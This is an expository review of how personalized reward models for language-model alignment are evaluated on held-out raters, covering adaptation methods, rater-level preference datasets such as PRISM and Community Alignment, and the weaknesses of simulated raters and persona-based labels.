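# Evaluating personalized reward models on held-out raters and synthetic personas

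## What a personalized reward model is and what its evaluation must show

A reward model is a program that scores a response to a prompt, giving higher numbers to responses that people are more likely to prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a large language model then learns to write responses that score well. Developers usually use one reward model for everyone. A personalized reward model's score also depends on the user. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this score as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y is the response and u is the user. The same terse answer can then score high for one person and low for another.

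Researchers have proposed many personalized reward models since 2024, usually reporting that personalization improves prediction. The strength of this evidence depends on how they tested the model, especially whether they tested it on people who had no part in its training.

### Comparisons and the pooled reward model

The data are comparisons. In each one a rater (a person, or a program standing in for one) gets a prompt x and two responses, y and y', and picks one of them. The rater gives no scores. To get from choices to scores, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates strengths from the results of paired contests, much as one might rate chess players from their wins and losses:

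P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))

Here sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If one scores 1 point higher, its probability is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores.

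A pooled reward model is a single r fitted to everyone's choices, with no record of who made each one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A pooled model fitted to many such choices scores the more popular answer about 0.04 higher, because sigmoid(0.04) is 0.51. If a developer always serves the popular answer, 49% of people always get the one they don't prefer. If the developer instead serves each answer in proportion to its popularity, everyone gets the one they don't prefer about half the time. No other scores would do better, because r(x, y) doesn't take the rater as an input.

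How much would it help to know the rater? Let p be the probability that a particular rater picks the first answer, and let E stand for the average over raters. Then

E[max(p, 1 − p)] ≥ max(E[p], 1 − E[p])

Barreto and colleagues explain this as a game. A player picks an answer, and a randomly drawn rater then accepts or rejects it. If the player doesn't know who the rater is, the best strategy is to pick the more popular answer, which wins at the rate on the right. A player who learns the rater's identity first wins at the rate on the left, which is never lower.

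Knowing who the rater is does not always raise the win rate. Let p be the probability that a given rater prefers the first of two responses. If p is 1 for 51% of raters and 0 for the rest, knowing the rater lifts the win rate from 0.51 to 1. If every rater is close to indifferent, with p = 0.51, the win rate is 0.51 with or without the rater's identity. Without rater identities, the two populations produce the same 51/49 split. They differ in rater noise, the rate at which a rater's recorded choice departs from the choice that rater would usually make. More generally, knowing the rater doesn't raise the win rate when all raters lean the same way, however strongly or weakly, so personalization can help only where raters lean in opposite directions.

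With more than two answers, a pooled model may not even follow the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people's preferences differ in ways the data doesn't record, standard preference learning combines them by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. If the example had a third answer, and the 51% ranked the answers A, B, C while the 49% ranked them B, C, A, then A would earn 1.02 points per ballot on average and B would earn 1.49. A model trained on pairs drawn with equal probability would therefore score B above A, although most people prefer A to B.

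### Three ways of adapting to a new rater

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that a separate reward model for each person would in theory personalize best, given enough data from each. But few people supply enough. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, put the usual number at 5 to 15 comparisons per person. Most methods therefore train a large shared part on many raters and fit only a small part to each new rater. A held-out rater is one whose comparisons were not used in training the shared part. The adaptation set is the few comparisons from that rater that the model may use to adjust to them.

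One method represents a person as a list of weights. A function phi(x, y), shared by all raters, returns several numbers called reward features for each response. Rater h has a weight vector w_h, and the score is the weighted sum r_h(x, y) = w_h · phi(x, y). Barreto and colleagues learn the features and the training raters' weights together, from comparisons labelled with anonymous rater IDs. For a held-out rater, they freeze the features and fit only the new weights by logistic regression, which is easy to solve and has a single best answer. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same form in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, as did *LoRe* (2025). When Barreto and colleagues instead fitted personal weights on features from a pooled model, which ignores rater IDs during training, the result predicted no better than the pooled model itself.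 They also prove that having too few training raters causes an error that more comparisons per rater cannot remove.

Variational preference learning, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), adapts to a new rater without any fitting. An encoder network takes the rater's earlier comparisons and returns a probability distribution over a latent vector z, a short list of numbers with no assigned meaning. The reward model takes z as an extra input and computes r(x, y, z). The two are trained together to predict raters' choices, with a penalty when the distribution of z moves far from a fixed starting distribution. The spread of the rater's distribution shows the remaining uncertainty about the rater, which helps in deciding what to ask next. This approach is easy to combine with personal weights on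 shared reward functions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a distribution for an unseen rater and derives the weights from it.

The remaining method puts information about the rater into a language model's prompt. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the rater's earlier comparisons, with the chosen responses marked, followed by the new pair to judge. A written profile can replace or accompany the earlier comparisons. Ryan and colleagues have a language model guess why a rater made each choice, and keep the guesses that help it predict the same rater's other choices. The model then writes a short persona from these guesses. Finally, they select the most informative comparisons to include with the persona. People can read and correct such a profile, unlike a latent vector.

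### A worked adaptation

The weight-vector method can be worked by hand in a small example with two features, detail and warmth, and a held-out rater who has made three choices. For each choice, the table gives the chosen response's feature values minus the rejected one's, and the probability the adapted model assigns to that choice.

| Comparison | Detail | Warmth | Probability after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
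| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 0.53 |

Logistic regression looks for the weights that make these choices most probable. Left alone it would never stop, because weights of (2, 1) agree with all three choices and doubling them always improves the fit. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore include a penalty of β/2 times the squared length of the weight vector. With β = 1, the best weights equal the sum of the three rows, each multiplied by the probability that the model still gives to the rejected response. Starting from weights of zero, those probabilities are all one half and the sum is (1, 0). The new weights change the probabilities, the probabilities change the weights, and the process settles at

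0.33 × (1, 0) + 0.36 × (1, −1) + 0.47 × (0, 1) = (0.69, 0.11)

This rater apparently cares a good deal about detail and hardly at all about warmth. If response A is two steps warmer than response B but one step less detailed, a pooled model with weights (0.3, 0.3) gives A a 57% chance of being preferred. The adapted model gives A a 39% chance, so it predicts B.

Three comparisons are little evidence, though. If the rater had clicked the wrong button in comparison 2, the two weights would have swapped values, and the model would have given A a 78% chance.

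### The claim that an evaluation has to support

Researchers test a personalized model by letting it adapt to a held-out rater and then evaluating it on that rater's remaining choices, the test comparisons. The usual metric is pair accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher. The personalization gain is this accuracy minus a pooled model's pair accuracy on the same comparisons.

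A personalized reward model is supposed to predict a person's new choices better because it has seen that person's earlier ones. A positive gain shows at most that the predictions are better. Evidence that the earlier choices are the reason has to come from altering them and checking whether the predictions change.

Poddar and colleagues did this by flipping some of the answers in the adaptation set. Their model still beat the pooled one when a quarter of the answers were flipped. With half flipped, the answers carried no information about the rater, and the gain vanished. Both results are what we would expect if the gain comes from the rater's choices.

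Models that read the earlier comparisons in a prompt have done much worse on a similar test. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt, so that it described a person with the opposite tastes. Of the predictions that had been correct, 86% stayed the same. The models did use the prompt. With one small language model and one set of simulated raters, including the earlier comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on the test data was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a rater had asked before. Their own method, which writes the earlier choices into a small set of the model's parameters, changed 78% of its predictions after the same swap, so the test itself is not at fault. The study used two language models, both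 with about a billion parameters or fewer, and a larger one might read the labels better.

Another option is to replace a person's whole history with somebody else's. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that choose among items, tested three models with either the person's own history or a stranger's of equal length. The person's own history raised scores substantially compared with no history, while the stranger's left them nearly unchanged. This is the right sort of evidence, but the two histories differ in more than taste, so taste may not explain the whole difference in scores.

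### What else can raise the score

A random person's history also differs from the rater's own in topic. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, studied this problem in a system that uses a reader's history to sort news articles into categories. Replacing the reader's history with a random reader's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, and 86% of that gap remained when both histories contained only category labels and no article text. For readers absent from training, their own history outperformed a random one by 7.9 points but outperformed a similar reader's by only 0.65, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The size of the effect may not carry over to reward modelling. But the same problem could arise in preference data, because participants in PRISM, a widely used dataset of real raters, often made several choices on one topic, as Ryan and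 colleagues point out.

Better fit to the dataset is probably a more common explanation. A personalized model has usually been trained on thousands of comparisons from the same dataset it is tested on, so it can learn what that dataset's raters like in general. When it is compared with a reward model trained on other data, this advantage looks just like personalization. In tests by Ryan and colleagues, a pooled model fine-tuned on the same datasets beat the earlier personalized models.

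Length works in much the same way. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that always choosing the longer response predicts raters' preferences better than chance on every preference dataset it examined. A reward model that learns to favor length will therefore score higher than one that doesn't, even if it has learned nothing about individual raters. Only the preference for length that raters share is a problem, since a model that detects how raters differ in that preference has learned something personal.

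One advantage of pair accuracy over error in predicted star ratings is that a program can't improve it by learning only how generous each rater is. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, describes imaginary raters who differ in both generosity and taste. A program that learns only their generosity halves the average error, from 1 star to 0.5, but orders pairs of items no better than chance. A rater's generosity cancels out in a comparison because only the difference between the two scores matters.

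Finally, the raters may be easy to infer because of how they were built. Much of the evidence comes from simulated raters, which are formulas, reward models or prompted language models that make choices in place of people. Poddar and colleagues built one benchmark with two simulated raters, one that always chose the more helpful response and one that always chose the more honest response, and kept only the pairs on which they disagreed. Any fixed answer to such a pair is right for exactly one rater, so a pooled model has to score about 50%, and it did. Variational preference learning scored 75%. But a program that knew the two rules could identify the rater from a single comparison, and the comparisons used for adaptation came from a fixed pool of at most 100 questions. With four simulated raters, who sometimes agreed, the gain over the pooled model shrank from 25 points to 8.

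A simulated rater can also have the same mathematical form as the model being tested. Barreto and colleagues simulate raters who like or dislike each of 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs, and choose by adding up the results. Their model assumes the same kind of weighted sum. After ten comparisons, it predicted about 70% of held-out raters' choices, while two large language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance with ten comparisons in the prompt. Few real people choose between answers by counting adverbs, so this result is weak evidence of how well those language models would predict a real person's choices. Simulated raters are also perfectly consistent by construction, whereas Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9.

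## Datasets that record individual raters

Most preference datasets can't test personalization on people, because they don't record who made each choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts about 169,000 comparisons by 115 people in HH, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic. HH doesn't link comparisons to people, so it can be used to train a pooled reward model but can't show whether a personalized one does better. A dataset also needs enough choices from each person. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) notes that OpenAssistant, a public dataset, identifies its roughly 10,000 contributors, but that the median contributor made fewer than five contributions.

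A test on held-out raters needs a consistent identifier for each rater and enough choices per rater for both an adaptation set and a test set. It also helps if several raters judge the same pair of responses, because their disagreements then can't be due to differences in what they saw.

Disagreement between raters could still be noise, which is why it is useful to ask the same rater a question more than once. Suppose everyone has the same taste but records the wrong choice 10% of the time, at random. Two raters will then disagree on 18% of pairs, and a single rater who judges the same pairs twice will also give different answers on 18% of them. Disagreement between raters is therefore evidence of differing tastes only when it exceeds the rate at which individual raters change their own answers.

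The table compares the four datasets that matter most here. It counts a choice among several responses as one choice.

| Dataset | Stable rater identity | Choices per rater | Several raters on the same responses | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | Median 19 | Almost never | Not by design |
| Reddit TL;DR | Yes | About 4,000, for 40 raters | Not used | Not used |
| Chatbot Arena | For some users | Usually few | Not by design | Not by design |
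| Community Alignment | Yes | Median 67 | At least 10 raters on 2,582 prompts | Not by design |

"Not used" means that the two personalization studies of Reddit TL;DR discussed below make no use of such data.

### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They matched the UK and US samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran another 33 country-specific studies to cover the rest of the world. The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

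Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Then they held conversations with language models, ideally six: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. They wrote all the prompts themselves. In the first turn, up to four models responded, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted the slider's position to a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores wouldn't anchor later ones.

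The model with the highest score continued the conversation. At each later turn it produced two responses, which differed only through random sampling, and the participant rated both. Kirk and colleagues used 21 models and told them to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings and participants wouldn't tire. They collected 8,011 conversations averaging 3.4 turns, for a total of 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated responses.

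PRISM contains ratings, so the number of comparisons per rater depends on how researchers convert them. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, extracts 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants, which is about 19 each, or roughly one per turn. *LoRe* reports an average of fewer than four training examples per person from half of each person's conversations, or roughly one per conversation. Four ratings from one opening turn could yield up to six pairs, but these would not be independent, because if A beat B and B beat C, then A also beat C.

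Many of the possible pairs are near-ties. About 70% of PRISM's turns are later turns, where both responses come from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that such responses were more alike and closer in score than responses from different models. When they ranked the models, they counted scores within five points as ties. A study that counts every difference as a choice gives 71 against 70 the same weight as 95 against 10. Some of the small differences must be noise, especially since Kirk and colleagues concede that a slider is more demanding than a simple choice and makes a person's ratings less consistent.

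Some raters also keep to a narrow range of the slider, while others spread their ratings widely. Turning ratings into comparisons removes most of this problem, as it does with differences in how generously they rate. When Raj corrected for each rater's use of the scale, the error in predicted ratings fell by 8.6%, but pair accuracy stayed at 68.3%.

The prompts are a harder problem because participants wrote their own, so hardly any two of them rated the same responses. Kirk and colleagues found some prompts that several people had asked in nearly the same words. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences differed among people who asked nearly the same question, but so did the responses they saw, so this is only suggestive evidence of differing tastes.

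The topics people raised also varied with who they were. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones. A rater's earlier comparisons therefore give information about their likely topics as well as their taste. This could inflate a personalization gain, as in the news-sorting study, where most of the benefit of a reader's own history came from its topics. It could also shrink the gain, because a pooled reward model takes the prompt as input. If people who ask about a subject tend to like the same kind of answer, the model can learn that without knowing who is asking. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) make this point about fine-tuning on pooled data in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up with 530 of the original participants.

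Finally, the 50-word limit makes it hard for PRISM to capture some tastes that probably matter in everyday use, such as how much detail or structure a person wants. A model could predict PRISM choices well and still predict these tastes poorly. Even under the limit, though, longer responses tended to get higher ratings.

### Reddit TL;DR and Chatbot Arena

Reddit TL;DR, by contrast, has few raters but many choices from each. A rater reads a Reddit post and picks the better of two summaries. *LoRe* keeps only raters with at least 50 labels, which leaves 40 raters who labelled an average of about 4,000 pairs each. It holds out half of them and uses 50 comparisons from each held-out rater for adaptation and about 2,000 for testing.

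With so many test comparisons, researchers can measure a model's accuracy for each rater. If its true accuracy for someone is 65%, the typical chance error over 2,000 comparisons is about 1 percentage point. Over four comparisons, about as many as *LoRe* has for each PRISM participant, it is 24 points. Researchers can use PRISM to estimate average accuracy over hundreds of people fairly precisely, but not to tell which of them the model serves well.

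Results from TL;DR's 20 held-out raters are weak evidence about people in general. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) uses the same 40 workers and, like *LoRe*, repeats the experiment with 20 random splits. This shows how much the result depends on the split but adds no new people. An adaptation set of 50 comparisons is also several times larger than the 5 to 15 that users typically supply, and preferences about summaries may not carry over to conversation.

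Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It has many users, but most cast few votes. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy put the number of users at about 200,000 and describe them as anonymous, with no persistent IDs. Some of the released data must have persistent IDs, however, because Ryan and colleagues include 131 Arena users in PersonalRewardBench, their benchmark for personalized reward models. People who vote often enough to qualify are unlikely to be typical visitors. Kirk and colleagues say that Arena draws on a narrow community and leans towards coding and other practical tasks. Many votes on such prompts probably depend on which answer is correct, so there is less for a personalized model to learn.

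### Community Alignment

Community Alignment comes closest to meeting all the needs. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four responses in each comparison and explained 44% of their choices in writing. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

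The researchers wrote the opening prompt for some conversations, and annotators wrote all the other prompts. The researchers' prompts made it possible for several people to judge the same responses, and at least 10 people did so for each of 2,582 prompts. These judgements make up at least 11% of the dataset. Researchers can use them to check whether a personalized model predicts different choices for different people when the prompt and the responses are the same. PRISM doesn't allow that check, because even participants who asked the same question generally saw different responses.

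Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary datasets hide people's disagreements because language models give such similar answers. Through the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each prompt, participants chose among four responses designed to differ: one leaning towards one set of values, one leaning the opposite way, a balanced one and a language model's default answer. Their choices varied widely within every country. The 21 language models the researchers tested nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression when they answered in English. When a model produced four separate responses to a prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

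Asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues call the technique negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely. They used it to generate three of the four responses in each opening turn of Community Alignment, and the fourth was a default response from Meta's Llama model.

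They also tested whether the choice of responses affects what a model can learn. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o always pick the response closer to a given value, such as traditional or secular. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original responses barely moved a model towards that value. When they used negatively correlated responses to the same prompts, the fine-tuned model beat the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o applied the same rule both times, so the responses must account for the difference. A small personalization gain on PRISM may therefore mean that its responses gave people little to disagree about, at least on these broad values.

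The same design makes it hard to generalize gains on Community Alignment to ordinary use. If the responses differ more than a chatbot's usual candidates would, people will disagree more often, and knowing who the rater is will improve predictions more. A fair estimate of the gain for a deployed system requires responses like those the system would produce.

### How filtering changes the data

Researchers rarely use all of PRISM. Raj could extract ratings for 1,396 of the 1,500 participants, presumably because the rest stopped after the survey. The studies then use very different rules to decide which data to keep.

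| Study | What it keeps | What is left | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | People with at least 6 rated responses | 1,394 of 1,396 people | 0.1% |
| *LoRe* | People with at least 6 conversations | 1,286 of 1,396 people | 8% |
| Kirk and colleagues | People with equal numbers of each conversation type | 6,669 of 8,011 conversations | 17% |
| Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy | Turns with four responses and a rating gap above about 30 points | 5,011 of 27,151 turns | 82% |

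The first two rules select different groups of participants. Almost everyone meets the six-response rule, because a single conversation can include six rated responses, four in the opening turn and two in the next. The six-conversation rule is stricter, since six is the full number that participants were supposed to hold. Participants who completed all six may also have rated more carefully than those who didn't. If so, a model would be somewhat more accurate on them than on PRISM participants in general.

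The last rule removes far more, mostly because of turns with too few responses rather than near-ties. About 19,000 of the turns are later ones, which have only two responses and can't qualify. About 63% of the roughly 8,000 opening turns survive. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report that their method kept its lead over a simpler one when they lowered the minimum gap to 20 or 10 points.

Even so, requiring a minimum gap between ratings can change the measured gain from personalization. Suppose a pooled model predicts 70% of clear choices correctly, a personalized model predicts 76%, and both get half of the near-ties right. If the data contains equal numbers of clear choices and near-ties, the gain is 3 points. Removing the near-ties raises it to 6 points with the same two models. A reader can't compare gains from two papers without knowing how close ratings were handled in each.

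The rule can also change whose preferences the data represents. A rater who scores everything between 60 and 80 never produces a 30-point gap, so the rule excludes them completely, however consistent their taste. Setting the threshold relative to each rater's own spread of ratings would avoid this.

### Results on PRISM with other labels

Some results reported under PRISM's name don't use its participants' choices. The clearest case is PReF, the reward-factorization method of Shenfeld and colleagues. They say they couldn't use the original data because their method needs several raters on the same prompts. Instead, they gave GPT-4o a participant's survey answers and asked which of two responses that person would prefer. They simulated the choices of 50 participants on each of 2,262 prompts chosen for being controversial, which produced about 110,000 labels.

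They also changed the responses. Each pair contains one response from PRISM and a rewrite of it by Qwen 2.5, a smaller language model, to suit a randomly chosen participant. Only the prompts, the survey profiles and half of the responses come from PRISM. On this data, a language-model judge preferred responses personalized with ten of a simulated participant's choices to non-personalized ones 80% of the time. This is evidence about predicting how GPT-4o acts out a profile, but these labels can't show whether the person behind the profile would have agreed.

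Checking the number of raters per prompt is a quick way to spot relabelled data. In the original data, nearly every prompt has one rater, so a study that reports 50 must have got its labels elsewhere. The check misses some cases, such as the experiment by Zhang and colleagues with PRISM's prompts, where GPT-4o replaced the human choices without adding raters. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy start from the participants' real ratings but reverse them for 25%, 50% or 75% of users partway through, to imitate a change of taste. Their results show how quickly a system recovers from an artificial reversal, but real changes of taste may differ considerably.

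*LoRe*, by contrast, describes using the participants' own feedback and mentions no relabelling. It reports 71% pair accuracy on held-out PRISM raters, against 61% for a pooled reward model, which would be a large gain from about four comparisons per person. Cai and colleagues ran the *LoRe* method themselves, applying the same minimum of six conversations and dividing people into halves in the same way. It reached 63.1%, while their pooled model reached 64.2%. Since both studies used the same filter, the discrepancy may instead come from how each turned ratings into pairs or trained its models. Until someone finds the cause, the 10-point gain is weak evidence that the method recovers individual preferences.

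## How simulated raters are built

PRISM has about 19 choices from each participant, and researchers can't easily go back for more. A simulated rater can judge any number of pairs, including responses that didn't exist when the researchers built it. Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters to test how well a personalized reward model picks responses. Language models wrote 40 new candidate responses to each prompt, and the personalized and pooled reward models each picked one. The researchers then used the simulated rater's formula to choose between the two picks. The personalized model's pick won more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

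Researchers know the rule behind every simulated choice, so they can check whether a model has recovered it. They can also decide how much the raters disagree, and the labels cost little. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) call human judgments the gold standard but consider them impractical to collect throughout a method's development. They don't claim that their simulated raters behave like people. They compare their approach to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Telling apart 120 breeds of dog is an artificial task, but they argue that progress on it implies progress on real applications.

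Simulated raters are a good substitute for people only if they are hard to predict for the same reasons. Each way of creating them builds in assumptions that may be false of people, and several of these assumptions make personalization look easier than it is.

### Formulas

Barreto and colleagues build their raters from 13 features, which also include a response's average word length and the share of its words that occur in the prompt. Each rater is a list of 13 weights, with +1 for each feature the rater likes and −1 for each one it dislikes, so there are 2^13 = 8,192 possible raters.

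They trained their model on the choices of 60 such raters and tested it on 500 held-out ones, using prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A pooled reward model predicted 62.6% of the held-out raters' choices. The personalized model's accuracy depended on the size of the adaptation set:

| Adaptation comparisons | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
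| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With 30 comparisons the gain is 14 points, although the accuracy is uncertain by about 8 points either way. With five or fewer, the personalized model did worse than the pooled one, probably because the method fits a new rater's weights without using what most raters have in common. This matters because users typically supply 5 to 15 comparisons. The sharp rise between five and ten comparisons is odd, and may reflect some difference between experiments, since the results for one, three and five come from an additional run.

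The gain also depends on how likely each rater is to like any given feature. The researchers set this chance at 70%, so a pooled model could do fairly well by assuming that everyone likes everything. At 50%, every rater would have an equally likely opposite, and no pooled model could beat 50% accuracy. Close to 100%, raters would be nearly alike and there would be little to personalize. Barreto and colleagues found that this setting hardly affected the personalized model's accuracy, provided the model learned at least 32 features, but the pooled model did better as the raters became more alike, so the gain shrank.

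The formula also guarantees that the raters suit the model, because both use the same kind of weighted sum. Once the model has learned the 13 features, it can reproduce any simulated rater exactly with the right weights. The training raters together care about all 13 features, so held-out raters are new only in their combination of likes and dislikes. A new human rater may care about something that didn't matter to any training rater, such as whether a response contains jokes. If the model never learned a feature for jokes, no set of weights can capture that preference.

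The instructions may partly explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance on these raters. Barreto and colleagues told the models to act as an impartial judge and be as objective as possible, although the task was to predict personal preferences such as a dislike of adverbs. In a follow-up, they used a rater who always chose the response that GPT-4 had scored as more helpful. Gemini correctly predicted 63% of this rater's choices with no examples and 62% with ten, while GPT-4o predicted 64% with ten. The models did better when the rater's preferences were close to their default judgments, but the examples still didn't help, at least for Gemini.

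### Reward models as raters

Barreto and colleagues also ran a harder test, using raters whose preferences they hadn't designed. Eight public reward models judged the UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers trained their model on the choices of seven, adapted it using 50 comparisons from the eighth, and tested it on the eighth's other choices. They repeated this with each reward model as the held-out rater, and did the same with ten reward models on the PersonalLLM data. In most cases the personalized model matched or significantly beat the pooled one.

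This is better evidence, since the held-out rater's preferences need not be a weighted sum of features the others share. But two things made the test easier. Six of the eight reward models on UltraFeedback come in pairs from the same developer, so the training raters often included a model that was probably closely related to the held-out one. Reward models also tend to agree with each other, so Barreto and colleagues removed every pair on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority. With eight raters, only 5–3 and 4–4 splits remain. A pooled model gives every rater the same answer, so it can be right for at most five of the eight on each pair, which limits its accuracy to about 62.5%.

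Barreto and colleagues expect a larger gain with real people, because a reward model trained on many people's choices averages out their individual tastes. People may well disagree with each other more than reward models do, but unlike reward models, they don't always give the same answer to the same question, which would reduce the gain.

Ten reward models make only ten raters. Zollo and colleagues create as many as they like by mixing them. A simulated user i scores a response as

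r_i(x, y) = w_1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_10 · RM_10(x, y)

where RM_1 to RM_10 are the reward models. The weights add up to 1 and differ from user to user. The users judge responses to 10,402 prompts, each of which has eight responses from leading language models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Zollo and colleagues used only strong models so that the users would disagree about taste instead of all rejecting the same bad answer.

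Each simulated user's weights on the reward models come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that add up to 1. The parameter α controls how even the weights are. When α is small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, and when it is large, every user gets almost the same even mixture. The personalization experiments use α = 0.05, at which a user's largest weight averages at least 0.7. Many users therefore have nearly the same preferences as one of the ten reward models, and a few comparisons may be enough to identify which one.

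These users also suit a model with shared features perfectly, because ten features are enough to represent them all. A held-out user is a new mixture of the same reward models as the training users. In their harder test, Barreto and colleagues did not use the held-out reward model in training at all.

Zollo and colleagues compared their mixed users with persona prompting, in which a model reads a description of a person and judges as that person would. They gave a reward model 1,000 personas from a public collection. Most personas had the same favourite among the eight responses on nearly 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for the mixed users. At least five of the eight responses were somebody's favourite on roughly 30% of prompts for the personas and 60% for the mixed users.

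This suggests that personas disagree too little, but the comparison has limits. Reward models learn to score responses, not to play a role, and the descriptions might affect a chat model's ratings more. The diversity of the mixed users also depends on α, and more disagreement isn't necessarily more realistic.

One PersonalLLM experiment shows that scores can rise without personalization. Zollo and colleagues had a small chat model, Llama 3 8B, answer a user's prompt after reading that user's favourite responses to similar prompts. These answers scored higher under the user's formula than answers written without examples. But scores also rose when the examples were the user's least favourite responses, mislabelled as favourites. All the examples came from stronger models, so even the wrong ones could help the small model write a better answer. Scores rose further when the researchers correctly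 labelled the same responses as the user's least favourite, and only this further rise shows that the model used what it was told about the user.

### Language models acting out personas

Many studies have a language model play the rater by giving it a persona. These personas differ in how much of the description a language model invented. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) orders them from combinations of census attributes, to tables that add details such as income or political affiliation, to free-form descriptions. Researchers often say little about whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies, found that 35% explicitly discussed representativeness, while 43% targeted a "general population" without defining it further.

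For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas. They sampled attributes from US census records of individual people, added personality traits and values, and had GPT-4 remove inconsistent profiles and fill in details such as lifestyle. They then took 3,868 questions from PRISM, chosen to be controversial, and matched them with personas at random. Because the matching was random, a persona's questions give no hint of its tastes, unlike a rater's questions in PRISM.

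For each persona and question, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 write an answer without seeing the persona, then rewrite it to suit the persona. They assumed the persona would always prefer the rewrite, which gave them 317,200 labelled pairs. When a language model acted out the personas and judged the pairs, its choices matched 96% of these labels.

That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the responses and to judge them. If GPT-4 wrongly treats retired farmers as preferring short answers, it will shorten the answer for a retired farmer and then choose it because it is short. They used a single model deliberately, to keep differences in ability between models out of the data and to make the benchmark easy to reproduce.

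The labels also contain a shortcut, because the chosen response is always a rewrite and the rejected one is always a first draft. A pooled reward model could in principle score 100% by learning to recognize rewrites. This may not be very hard, since GPT-4o judged about a third of persona-tailored answers to be unsubtle in a related test. A high score on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about a particular persona. Pairing two rewrites made for different personas would remove the shortcut.

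Castricato and colleagues also compared GPT-4's role-playing with that of people. They recruited 80 participants and had four of them act out each of 20 personas on ten questions. GPT-4's agreement with the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both responses were equally popular overall, those values would correspond to agreement on 80–90% of pairs. Because the participants were also imitating the personas, the result shows only that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from a description. Someone who actually fits the description might choose differently.

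*Personalized Soups* (Jang et al., 2023) uses much simpler personas. Each user wants answers that are either easy enough for a schoolchild or suitable only for a PhD student, either concise or very informative, and either friendly or unfriendly, which makes eight users in total. Each preference is as common as its opposite, so if two responses differ in only one of these ways, any fixed choice between them is wrong for half the users. Jang et al. tell the model what each user wants, so their experiments don't test whether it can infer this from earlier choices.

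Jang and colleagues trained their reward models on four comparisons for each of 10,000 prompts. GPT-4 judged only one of the four, between two responses written for the same preference. For the other three, the researchers assumed that a response written for the preference beats both a neutral response and one written for the opposite preference, and that the neutral response beats the opposite one.

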